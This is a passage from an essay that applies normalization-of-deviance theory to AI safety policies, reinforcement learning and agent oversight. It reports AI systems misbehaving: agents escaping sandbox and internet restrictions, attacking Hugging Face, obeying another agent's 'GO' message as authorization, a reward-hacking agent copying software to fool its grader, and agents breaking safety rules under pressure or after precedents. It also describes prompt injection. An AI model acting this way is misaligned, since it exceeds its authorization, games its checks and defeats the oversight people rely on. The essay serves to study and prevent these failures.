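*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, found that Anthropic broadened this exception in the policy's second version. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press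 the US government to regulate. This reversed the 2023 footnote, but Anthropic left the change out of its changelog of that version's most notable changes.

OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, had none. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

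Anthropic had pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this pledge with two lists: measures the company will take regardless of what others do, and stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Rivals, previously covered in a footnote, became central to the policy.

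Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. It makes no promise about a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic says that situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

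Anthropic said it also made the change because its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest security standards without government help. Williams and Freund report another argument, that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Production pressure could plausibly distort a risk assessment in this way, but removing the trigger to prevent that also removes the obligation to stop.

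Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy but later changed their minds. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause under the old pledge, so they preferred an honest policy to one the company would break. They also noted that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and that it now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without becoming more open.

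### A threshold that moved as models approached it

The change to the rules on automated research looks more like normalization. Until February 2026, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to describe the most pressing risks from a model with harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

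On February 10, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later it dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

Anthropic has since redefined the higher threshold twice. In April it explained that the threshold concerned the speed of AI progress as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only kept progress at its old pace, even if progress would have been half as fast without them. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate.

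That definition is coherent, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to specify. But a company that revises a limit while its models are approaching it becomes a poor judge of whether they have crossed it. NASA's engineers also had technical reasons each time they revised their limits on erosion.

Anthropic still addressed the subject despite the change. On the day it published its doubts about Opus 4.6, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work. It had promised such reports when it launched the previous model.

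Revisions after February strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also advises on changes to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In the July version of the policy, Anthropic committed to stating publicly when it had removed material from a risk report. But it also stopped promising the full report to all employees with regular clearance and now promises it to at least 200, citing sensitive information and the company's growth. Restricting access is an ordinary security measure, but it is also how structural secrecy begins, because employees who do not see the full report are less able to notice what is missing from it.

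### Time for testing

Developers can also loosen a standard without changing a published rule, by giving testers less time. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sometimes given its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months in the past. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

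Both accounts can be true. Automated tests find known dangers much faster, but people may still need time to discover unexpected ones. When neither finds anything, a shorter test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a longer one, but the results look the same in a release document.

### What the revisions suggest

Barkett and colleagues' prediction about rivals has come true. In 2023 Anthropic rejected rivals' conduct as an excuse for loosening its own standards, but it accepted that excuse in a footnote in 2024 and made it central to its policy in 2026. OpenAI added its own clause between those two changes. Some of the policies' wording has also become more permissive.

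The timing of the revisions fits neither of the two patterns well. Several came when a rule was about to become a burden for Anthropic. The company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the month it first had to meet it, and dropped the lower research threshold when it could barely show that its models were below that threshold. Anthropic may have been avoiding the burden, but it may also have been learning, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule only when they have to apply it. An outsider would need access to the drafts and internal discussions, as Vaughan had at NASA, to tell these explanations apart.

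Anthropic's stated reasons for loosening its rules also do not include the one central to Vaughan's theory, that earlier models had caused no disaster. Perhaps no company would put that reason in writing today, but NASA's managers openly cited their safe flights.

Anthropic's recommendations to the industry still describe the safeguards that it thinks would keep the risk low, but it admits that it may go ahead without them. It did not claim in February 2026 that the danger had turned out to be smaller. At NASA, by contrast, the standard itself moved until the damage seemed normal. Rasmussen's model fits Anthropic's case better, because in it competition pushes people toward the boundary of safe operation even when their beliefs about the danger stay the same. Outsiders can criticize a stated gap between what a company recommends and what it does more easily than a standard that has quietly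 moved, but the gap could still become the baseline for the next decision.

### Users who stop checking

People who use AI agents may also relax their standards. In December 2025, the programmer Simon Willison drew attention to an essay on this danger by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Both worry especially about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent obeys them (Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*).

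Rehberger notes that language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker is trying to mislead them, yet companies let model output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so vendors and customers gradually reduce human checks, reasoning that "it worked last time". He writes that organizations confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

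Inferring safety from a clean record is a worse mistake here than it was with the shuttle, because the harm depends on someone attacking. Suppose that one task in 10,000 exposes an agent to hidden instructions and that the agent obeys them half the time. A user who runs 1,000 tasks has a 95% chance of seeing no harm. The chance would be 100% with an agent that never obeyed such instructions, so a clean record barely distinguishes a vulnerable agent from a secure one. If attackers then become interested and one task in 100 carries hidden instructions, the same vulnerable agent has a 99% chance of doing harm within the next 1,000 tasks, though the user still has a favourable impression of it.

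Rehberger's essay is an argument, with no measurements of how people's habits change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

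Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. This may be an improvement, since a person who approves hundreds of harmless steps soon stops reading them. Part of the difference may also arise because people whose agents served them badly are less likely to reach 750 sessions. The study did not test whether the interruptions would stop an attack, which is what matters most for Rehberger's concern. Users interrupt when they notice a problem, and an attacker who hides instructions in a web page is trying to keep them from noticing.

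### Pauses and a shelved release

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that people in AI know far more about the risk of drift than people at NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. AI companies have safety teams and publish research on how their own systems might fail. Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a deadline by three days. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness cannot prevent normalization while the pressures behind it remain, but they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

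Events in August and September 2026 offer some evidence on this question. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, after the attack on Hugging Face, it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and its developers adjust it toward those that earned more reward. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped further training and testing with tools for its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions.

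These pauses delayed the companies in a close race, so they are evidence that some people at AI companies will stop for safety. They are weaker evidence against drift, because each one followed an incident that was hard to dismiss. Airlines and NASA also acted after visible failures, but drift theory concerns the quiet periods between them.

The pauses show that a company's written rules are an imperfect guide to its conduct. In February, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, but it paused part of its training in the summer. By then it had added to its policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations its commitments did not cover.

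OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against drift. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relayed a report that the company had dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. No accident with that model forced the decision, although it came within weeks of several other accidents. OpenAI stopped a release over a test result it could have called tolerable, whereas NASA did not stop launches when the first O-ring came back burned.

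## Whether learning systems follow the same pattern

Reinforcement learning also changes an AI system in small steps, according to which actions have earned reward so far. The system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, can therefore become riskier without anyone choosing more risk. Rasmussen described ordinary work in much the same way, with savings in cost and effort in place of reward.

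The other parts of the two processes correspond unevenly:

| In an organization | In a reinforcement learner | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | The reward, which favours whatever scores higher | Close |
| Safety margin | The distance between what the policy usually does and what causes accidents | Close, but the policy need not contain any measure of it |
| Near miss | An ordinary success, unless the designers count closeness to danger as a cost | Weak |
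| Baseline | The current estimate of what an action is worth | Partial, since it summarizes results and not past approvals |
| Safety standard | A limit on accidents that the designers set | Partial, since training does not move it |
| Structural secrecy | Nothing | None |
| Shared belief about acceptable risk | Nothing | None |

The gaps at the bottom of the table matter most for Vaughan's theory. Barkett and colleagues stress that normalization of deviance begins in an organization's structure and culture, not in anyone's calculation. A simple policy is the product of calculation only. It has no reporting lines where a warning could get lost and no review meetings where colleagues could agree that a warning was harmless.

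The dependence on events that actually occur remains. Engineers can at least imagine an accident or provoke one on a test stand, but a basic learner has only its own results.

### An action that nearly always pays better

Suppose a learner can choose between two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 1. The risky one gives a reward of 1.1, except that on average once in 10,000 tries it gives a loss of 1,999. Its average reward is 0.9999 × 1.1 − 0.0001 × 1,999, or about 0.9, so the safe action is better. But a learner that tries the risky action 1,000 times has a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of having no loss. It then records an average of 1.1 for the risky action and switches to it.

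About 10% of learners record a loss in their first 1,000 tries. With one loss, their average for the risky action is −0.9, which is far too low but leads them to the right choice.

The other 90% keep taking the risky action, so they will probably suffer the loss later, but it may not change their behaviour. One loss lowers a running average by about 2,000 divided by the number of tries, so it brings the average below 1 only if it comes within the first 20,000 tries. About 14% of learners go longer than that without a loss, and they keep choosing the risky action after their first one.

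The figure of 1.1 is the true average of what happened, but it is a wrong estimate of the long-run average, which is 0.9. People who learned by pressing buttons in Hertwig's experiments made a similar mistake. Pooling experience would correct it, and airlines benefit from pooling in the same way. If 1,000 learners pooled their first 1,000 tries each, their joint average would almost certainly fall within a few hundredths of 0.9, but the million tries would include about 100 losses of 1,999 each.

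A learning system can also forget how to avoid a disaster. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents learning video games while a person, and later a program, blocked their catastrophic actions. After one agent had mastered Pong, the probability its network gave to a catastrophic action still fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3. Its attempts at catastrophic actions declined only when the researchers switched learning off. This suggests that continued training was overwriting what the agent had learned, possibly because an agent that avoids a disaster stops collecting examples of it.

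Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) proposed a remedy for this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They trained a second model to predict the chance of a catastrophe in the near future, and subtracted a penalty based on that prediction from the values the agent was trained to assign to its actions.

### A penalty that fades when nothing goes wrong

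Designers can also give a learner an explicit safety limit. In constrained reinforcement learning, they define a cost, such as 1 for each accident, and a permitted accident rate d. Training then maximizes

reward − L × cost,

where L is a penalty weight. After each batch of experience, the training program updates the weight:

L = max(0, L + h(c − d)),

where c is the accident rate in that batch and h is a step size that sets how strongly the weight reacts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a learned price for breaking the limit.

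Among safe reinforcement learning methods, Lagrangian methods come closest to Rasmussen's model. The reward pushes the policy toward the boundary of safe operation, as cost and effort gradients push an organization in his model. The penalty for unsafe behavior pushes back, as a safety campaign does, and it weakens when violations are rare.

If L = 5, h = 10 and d = 0.01, a batch without accidents changes the weight L by 10 × (0 − 0.01), or −0.1, so fifty such batches bring it to zero. If a shortcut adds 0.03 to the reward and 0.01 to the chance of an accident, its penalty at L = 5 is 0.05, and the policy does better without it. After 20 accident-free batches, L is 3 and the penalty equals the gain, and from then on training favours the shortcut.

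Accidents push the weight up again. A batch in which 10% of attempts end in an accident raises it by 10 × (0.10 − 0.01), or 0.9, which is nine times what a quiet batch subtracts. The weight therefore holds steady on average when one batch in ten is that bad and the rest are quiet, for an overall accident rate of 1%. The earlier calculation gave the same one-in-ten frequency for an organization that restores nine units of margin after a near miss for every one it trims, but this rule raises the weight only after accidents.

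Much of this is what the designers asked for. They wanted the most reward possible with at most one accident in 100 attempts. A policy that never has an accident may be giving up reward for safety that nobody required, so lowering the penalty is the right response.

The same fall in the penalty weight is drift when the accident-free batches are poor evidence of safety. A policy with a true accident rate of 1% per attempt has only a 0.7% chance of completing fifty batches of ten attempts without an accident. With two attempts per batch, the chance is 37%, so the penalty can vanish through luck.

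Larger batches do not solve a second problem. The policy built its safety record while the penalty was in force, so the record is weak evidence of how it will behave without one. A town could make the same mistake by removing the traffic lights at a junction because nobody had crashed there since they were installed. The rule will correct the mistake, but only after crashes have occurred, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a road.

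The permitted rate d stays where the designers set it, however long the quiet period lasts, whereas NASA's limit moved. The penalty rule therefore reproduces the pressures Rasmussen described, but not the change of standard Vaughan described, unless the designers raise d.

Experiments have found both harmless and harmful versions. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the weight through simulated navigation and movement tasks. On average, it peaked early, at between a quarter and a half of its maximum, and then declined slowly. One would expect this of a system that learns to stay within its limit, so the decline alone does not indicate growing danger.

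*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a worse case. Its learners decided how long to wait between corrections to a simulated machine, with a permitted violation rate of 1%. On a pendulum task, the best version saved during training broke the safety condition 7.95% of the time, and the final version broke it 43% of the time on average. The final rate varied between training runs almost as much as a 43% average allows, so some runs must have stayed nearly safe while others failed almost constantly. The researchers attribute the decline to a penalty weight that did not hold.

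Slow reaction is a known cause of such trouble. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the penalty weight is a running total of past excesses. It is still low when accidents begin to rise, and it keeps growing until they have fallen back to the limit. Accidents and the penalty therefore rise and fall in turn, much as Polidoro's organizations swing between safety and their other goals. In their tests, Stooke and his colleagues reduced these swings by adding two terms to the update, one that responds to the current excess and one that responds to how fast accidents are increasing.

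*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle of too little penalty followed by too much in systems that learn a separate weight for each situation. Its method adds a penalty term that grows with the square of the violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Both methods make the penalty respond sooner, but neither can help with a danger missing from the cost signal.

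### Accidents missing from the data

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example of that failure. The learner practises inside a model of the world built from past data. An unsafe action earns a reward of 1 and a safe one earns 0, and no accidents are permitted. The data happen to contain no accidents, so the model predicts none for either action, and the learner picks the unsafe one. Real accidents then keep increasing the weight on the accident penalty without limit, but the predicted penalty is zero, so the policy does not change. An organization would be in a similar position if it kept increasing its emphasis on safety without knowing which of its practices were dangerous.

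One remedy is to count near misses against the learned policy. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in a highway simulation whenever a car comes too close to another vehicle, because collisions are too rare in short simulations to reveal changes in safety. In Dillon and Tinsley's rover experiments, by contrast, near misses made people bolder.

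*Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on predicting road crashes, gives the statistical reason. The relative error of an estimated crash rate is about 1/√(Np), where N is the number of traffic samples and p is the chance of a crash in each. With a million samples and one crash per 100,000, the error is about 32%. Counting near misses as well, at one per 1,000 samples, reduces the error to about 3%. But that 3% applies to the combined rate of crashes and near misses. To get the crash rate alone, researchers must also know what share of near misses turn into crashes.

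Another remedy is to stop treating an accident-free record as proof of zero risk. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, simulated a car that could take a long safe road or a short one through three hazardous squares. About 27% of drives on the short road ended in a crash. A planner designed to avoid the worst outcomes still took the short road as long as its data contained no crashes, because it estimated the risk as zero. A second planner, which assumed the highest crash rate reasonably compatible with the data, never crashed.

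For a hazard that has caused no crash so far, the highest loss rate compatible with the record is calculated in the same way as the 11.7% upper bound for the shuttle's first 24 flights. With the same 5% cut-off, 1,000 tries without a loss in the two-action example are compatible with a loss rate of up to 0.3%, at which the risky action would be worth about −4.9. A learner using this rule would need about 60,000 tries without a loss before it accepted the action. It would also have to know that a loss of 1,999 was possible, which it could not learn from a clean record.

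Some recent methods give up part of the learning to avoid unsafe actions. *Learning When to Act* compares the fading penalty with an override that replaces any action it predicts to be unsafe. The override had no violations, by construction, but its guarantee depends on how accurately it predicts danger. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, designed an algorithm that may decline to act and learns only where it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, which roughly means in situations close to familiar ones.

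Waiting for failures is especially expensive with AI agents that act on the internet. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often failures occur. The method samples from an altered system that fails more often, then weights each failure by how much less likely the original system was to produce it. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance in the original and a one-in-100 chance in the altered system, each observed failure counts as one ten-thousandth. Developers can then estimate how often a rare failure occurs from a modest number of tests, but they will miss any kind of failure the altered system never produces.

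### Precedents within a single session

Language models can also shift their behaviour without new training, because their earlier actions remain in the text they are working from. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest counterpart so far to a baseline set by the last accepted case, in tests of small models that decide whether to carry out requests on a user's files and payments. In one test, a model correctly deleted a file after a legal hold on it had ended, and a few files later it deleted another whose hold was still active.

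The researchers compared sessions that differed only in one earlier item, which was either an ordinary file or one whose restriction had been lifted. In the most affected of 13 models, violations rose from 84 to 813 in 1,536 sessions. Violations increased in every model, though in two the increase could have been chance. When the researchers changed the record to show that the model had skipped the earlier file, the model became more likely to skip the restricted one too. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect. Further training on queues that paired lifted and active restrictions ended nearly all violations.

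Most of the models that the researchers asked for a verdict labelled the restricted item as allowed before acting on it. In this they resemble NASA's managers, who thought they were following the rules. But one correct decision was enough to lead the models to this error, without a run of successes or any feedback on how that decision had turned out.

Pressure to finish a task can produce behavior closer to that of the amoral calculator. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied agents that could not reach their goal within the safety rules. The agents tended to sacrifice safety for the goal, and those with stronger reasoning did so faster because they constructed justifications for the violation. Jiang and Tang call this "normative drift", but it differs from a standard loosening over months without incident, because these agents had no permitted way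 to reach their goal.

### What OpenAI found in its training run

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed the training of the model that had done most of it. Over one training run, the model's agents increasingly probed and exploited parts of their computing environment outside their tasks, especially when the tools or internet access a task seemed to need were missing or broken. Some of these attempts earned reward. For example, one agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead, and the grader scored the copy as a success.

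In the two-action example, the learner overrates the risky action because it has not yet met a real loss, and enough experience corrects the error. In OpenAI's run, the reward itself was wrong, so more experience could only strengthen the habit. If no permitted method can complete a task, honest work earns no reward and successfully getting around the rules earns full reward, with no luck involved. Similarly, a salesman who forges signatures because his company pays for every signed contract is responding to the payment, not misjudging the risk after a run of good luck. OpenAI's finding looks much more like this ordinary reinforcement of rewarded acts than like normalization of deviance.

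OpenAI wrote only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's later conduct, and it has not reported a comparison run in which such acts went unrewarded. A model that grows more capable will find more ways around its restrictions even without that reinforcement. It is also hard to separate violations from acceptable problem-solving, because developers often want an agent to discover shortcuts.

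OpenAI's remedies fit the diagnosis because, in terms of the penalty rule, they add a penalty where training had applied none. The company is making wider use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task and reward it for reporting that the task is broken or for stopping safely. It also plans thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run.

The attack itself had more in common with an organization, because the agents could influence one another. One agent paused, reasoning that it should not harm real systems outside its task. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization. Other agents refused to take part and described the hacking as unethical. All of this happened within days, whereas NASA took years to accept damaged O-rings.

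Drift may describe the people who ran the training better than it describes the model. A grader that rewards cheating counts it as a success, so on a chart of scores, a run with more cheating can look like one with more skill. OpenAI identified these cases when it reviewed the records after the attack. Until then, the scores would have reassured staff who relied on them in the same way that each safe landing reassured NASA's managers.

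## What stops the drift

An organization can stop drift only by consulting something that its record of successes leaves out, such as the original standard or the judgement of someone who gains nothing from going ahead.

### Keeping the baseline still

A reviewer can apply the same rule every time and still let a standard slide a long way. Suppose she accepts any damage up to 20% worse than the last damage she accepted. After ten decisions she may be accepting damage about 6.2 times as bad as at the start (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). If she always measured the 20% from the original limit, she would refuse a second 20% increase.

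The original limit is easiest to defend if people write it down before any results arrive, when no launch or release is at stake. Thiokol, by contrast, calculated its maximum for O-ring erosion only after rings had come back burned, so the figure had to allow for damage that had already happened.

Written limits can also be too strict to last, like the shuttle's ban on foam loss. An organization needs a legitimate way to change a bad limit, or staff will ignore it. Whoever proposes a change should be able to explain what the organization has learned about the hazard since it set the limit. A new test may justify the change, but another year without an accident usually doesn't.

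If a waiver has an end date, someone has to justify it again to renew it. The waiver that Weeks signed for the booster joints in March 1983 was still in force when Challenger flew almost three years later. The Columbia investigators found that NASA had waivers for more than 3,000 parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and that more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. But an end date is not enough, as Mulloy's flight-by-flight waivers of the 1985 launch constraint showed. Each renewal has to start from the original requirement, not from the damage seen on earlier flights.

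Barkett and colleagues want AI developers to treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof", so that each more capable generation of models needs new evidence. The support for all these rules comes mainly from accidents that happened without them, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of organizations with and without the rules would provide.

### Near misses without blame

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

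The FAA responded with a scheme for reporting such events, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began running it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may telephone with questions, then remove the names and alert the FAA and the industry to hazards. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA does not penalize them, with exceptions for crimes, accidents and repeat offenders. The system is confidential rather than anonymous, because the analysts know who wrote a report until they have had a chance to ask questions. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI, though they call NASA's anonymous.

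People in aviation now submit roughly 100,000 reports a year. It is hard to tell how much the reports have improved airline safety, because the FAA also ordered airlines to install ground-proximity alarms after the TWA crash, and much else improved later. The reports also can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

The system can fail because people don't report a problem or because their reports don't lead to action. Mechanics at Alaska Airlines would have had no reason to report a greasing interval that everyone regarded as normal. In the months after the Lion Air crash, several American pilots did report problems with the 737 MAX to the system, some describing an unexpected nose-down movement and one complaining of an inadequate manual, but the aircraft kept flying until the second crash.

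Protection from blame matters at AI companies too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside safety evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee who notices something odd may now hesitate to mention it to an outsider.

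### Imagining worse luck

The rover experiments found that near misses reassure people who look only at how they ended. Some airlines therefore sort their incident reports by the accident that would most plausibly have followed and by the strength of the barriers that remained. On shuttle flight 51-B, that accident would have been the loss of the crew, and the only remaining barrier was a rubber ring that hot gas had already begun to erode.

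The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has quantified such judgements since 1979 by estimating how likely each serious event at a power plant was to damage the reactor core. The same method works for 51-B. If the secondary ring had a 10% chance of failing that day, the flight counts as a tenth of an accident. It was the shuttle's 17th flight, so the record up to then is 0.1 accidents in 17 flights, or about 1 in 170 per flight. The 10% is a guess, but even 1% would give about 1 in 1,700, nearly 60 times the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

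In a premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines before anything has gone wrong that its plan has already failed disastrously. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure before discussing them, so a junior member can name a weakness without seeming disloyal. Barkett and colleagues propose that AI developers do this before each release and construct the chain of decisions that could lead to a failure, which would force them to state how much risk they are accepting.

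The evidence for premortems is thin. A 1989 experiment found that people gave longer and more concrete explanations of an outcome when told it had certainly happened. Advocates of premortems often cite it as showing that people become 30% better at identifying why things go wrong, but it did not test whether the explanations were right. A later experiment by Klein and two colleagues found that a premortem lowered students' confidence in a university's plan for a flu epidemic more than other ways of criticizing the plan did. Lower confidence is useful to a group that has seen only success, but neither study counted accidents.

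A premortem would also have added little on the eve of the Challenger launch. Boisjoly had already told the managers how the joint might fail, and they wanted proof.

### Making the boundary visible

Rasmussen often found that people adapted to a local safety improvement in ways that cancelled it out. A wider margin can be lost this way because people under pressure to be efficient soon see it as unnecessary. He proposed instead that organizations identify the boundary of safe operation, make it visible to the people working near it, and let them practise recovering when they get too close. He thought that working near a known boundary might be safer than relying on a wide margin that would erode unpredictably.

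Nobody on the bridge of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could see whether the bow doors were closed. In 1988, the year after the ferry capsized, governments changed the international rules to require indicator lights on the bridge. But such lights can mislead a crew if their sensors don't detect the failure. The ferry *Estonia* lost its bow visor in a Baltic storm in 1994 and sank, killing 852 people. The lights on its bridge depended on the position of locking bolts, so they could indicate a secure door while the bow was coming apart.

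OpenAI has begun to look for a boundary in this way. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from its training systems, escape their restrictions or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access. Like the programmers who tried to break the shuttle's software, OpenAI's staff can learn from a failure before it hurts anyone. The method reveals only the escape routes that today's models can find, so OpenAI has to repeat it as the models improve. Probing a boundary is also dangerous, as when agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face.

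Making limits visible does little if people have no slack to respond to them. A hospital in Springfield, Missouri, had booked its operating rooms so fully that emergencies kept displacing planned operations. In 2002 it set one room aside for unplanned cases. Surgeons expected to lose capacity, but the hospital performed about 5% more operations because the schedule became more stable. Slack is still hard to keep because unused capacity looks like waste on quiet days.

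### What NASA changed, and what came back

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring, heaters and a metal lip to keep the joint from opening. NASA then flew 110 more missions without losing a shuttle to a booster failure. In 1986, President Reagan took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, which removed one reason to fly so often.

The organizational reforms did not last as well. On the Presidential Commission's advice, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters whose head reported to the agency's administrator. But that office had no direct authority over the safety staff at the field centres, who were still funded by the programs they were checking. Safety staff attended the meetings about Columbia's foam strike but contributed little. The Columbia investigators concluded that NASA had not done what the earlier commission intended. After Challenger,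 NASA had also moved control of the shuttle program from Johnson Space Center to headquarters, but it reversed the move in 1996. The loss of commercial customers had eased the schedule pressure on the shuttle, but the deadline for the space station restored it.

The investigators wanted an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements, hold the sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In October 2002, this authority would have classified the foam loss, a decision that instead fell to managers facing the Node 2 deadline.

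The US Navy created SUBSAFE after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Under SUBSAFE, a manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule may choose among technically acceptable options but may not waive a technical requirement. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. This is probably the best evidence that an independent authority can maintain a standard for decades, although submarines and crew training also improved in other ways.

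NASA created its technical authority in 2005 under the agency's chief engineer. Within about a year, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the role to the engineering departments of the field centres and funded it separately from the programs. On the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, the tank shed another large piece of foam. It missed the shuttle, but NASA still stopped flying for almost a year, a much stronger response to a near miss than in 1988.

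Before the next flight, the chief engineer and the head of safety recommended against launching because other parts of the tank could still lose foam. Griffin overruled them. The two officials recorded their objection but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight landed safely, but that is weak evidence that Griffin was right. Unlike in 1986, the objection reached the top of the agency, and Griffin personally took responsibility for rejecting it.

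Normalization of deviance then reappeared in another NASA program, even though few organizations knew more about it by then. On July 16, 2013, water flooded the helmet of the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano during a spacewalk, and by the time he got back inside the space station he could barely see or hear. His helmet had also contained water after a spacewalk a week earlier, and the team had blamed a leaking drink bag. NASA's investigators found that people had come to regard small amounts of water in helmets as normal.

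Outside regulators can drift too. In late 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection. The commission let the owner run the plant until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The commission's inspector general found that the commission had in effect required itself to have absolute proof of danger before acting, and that the cost to the owner had influenced the decision.

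### Safety cases for AI training

Some industries put the burden of proof on the operator by requiring a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to build or release.

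On September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still writing the framework at the time.

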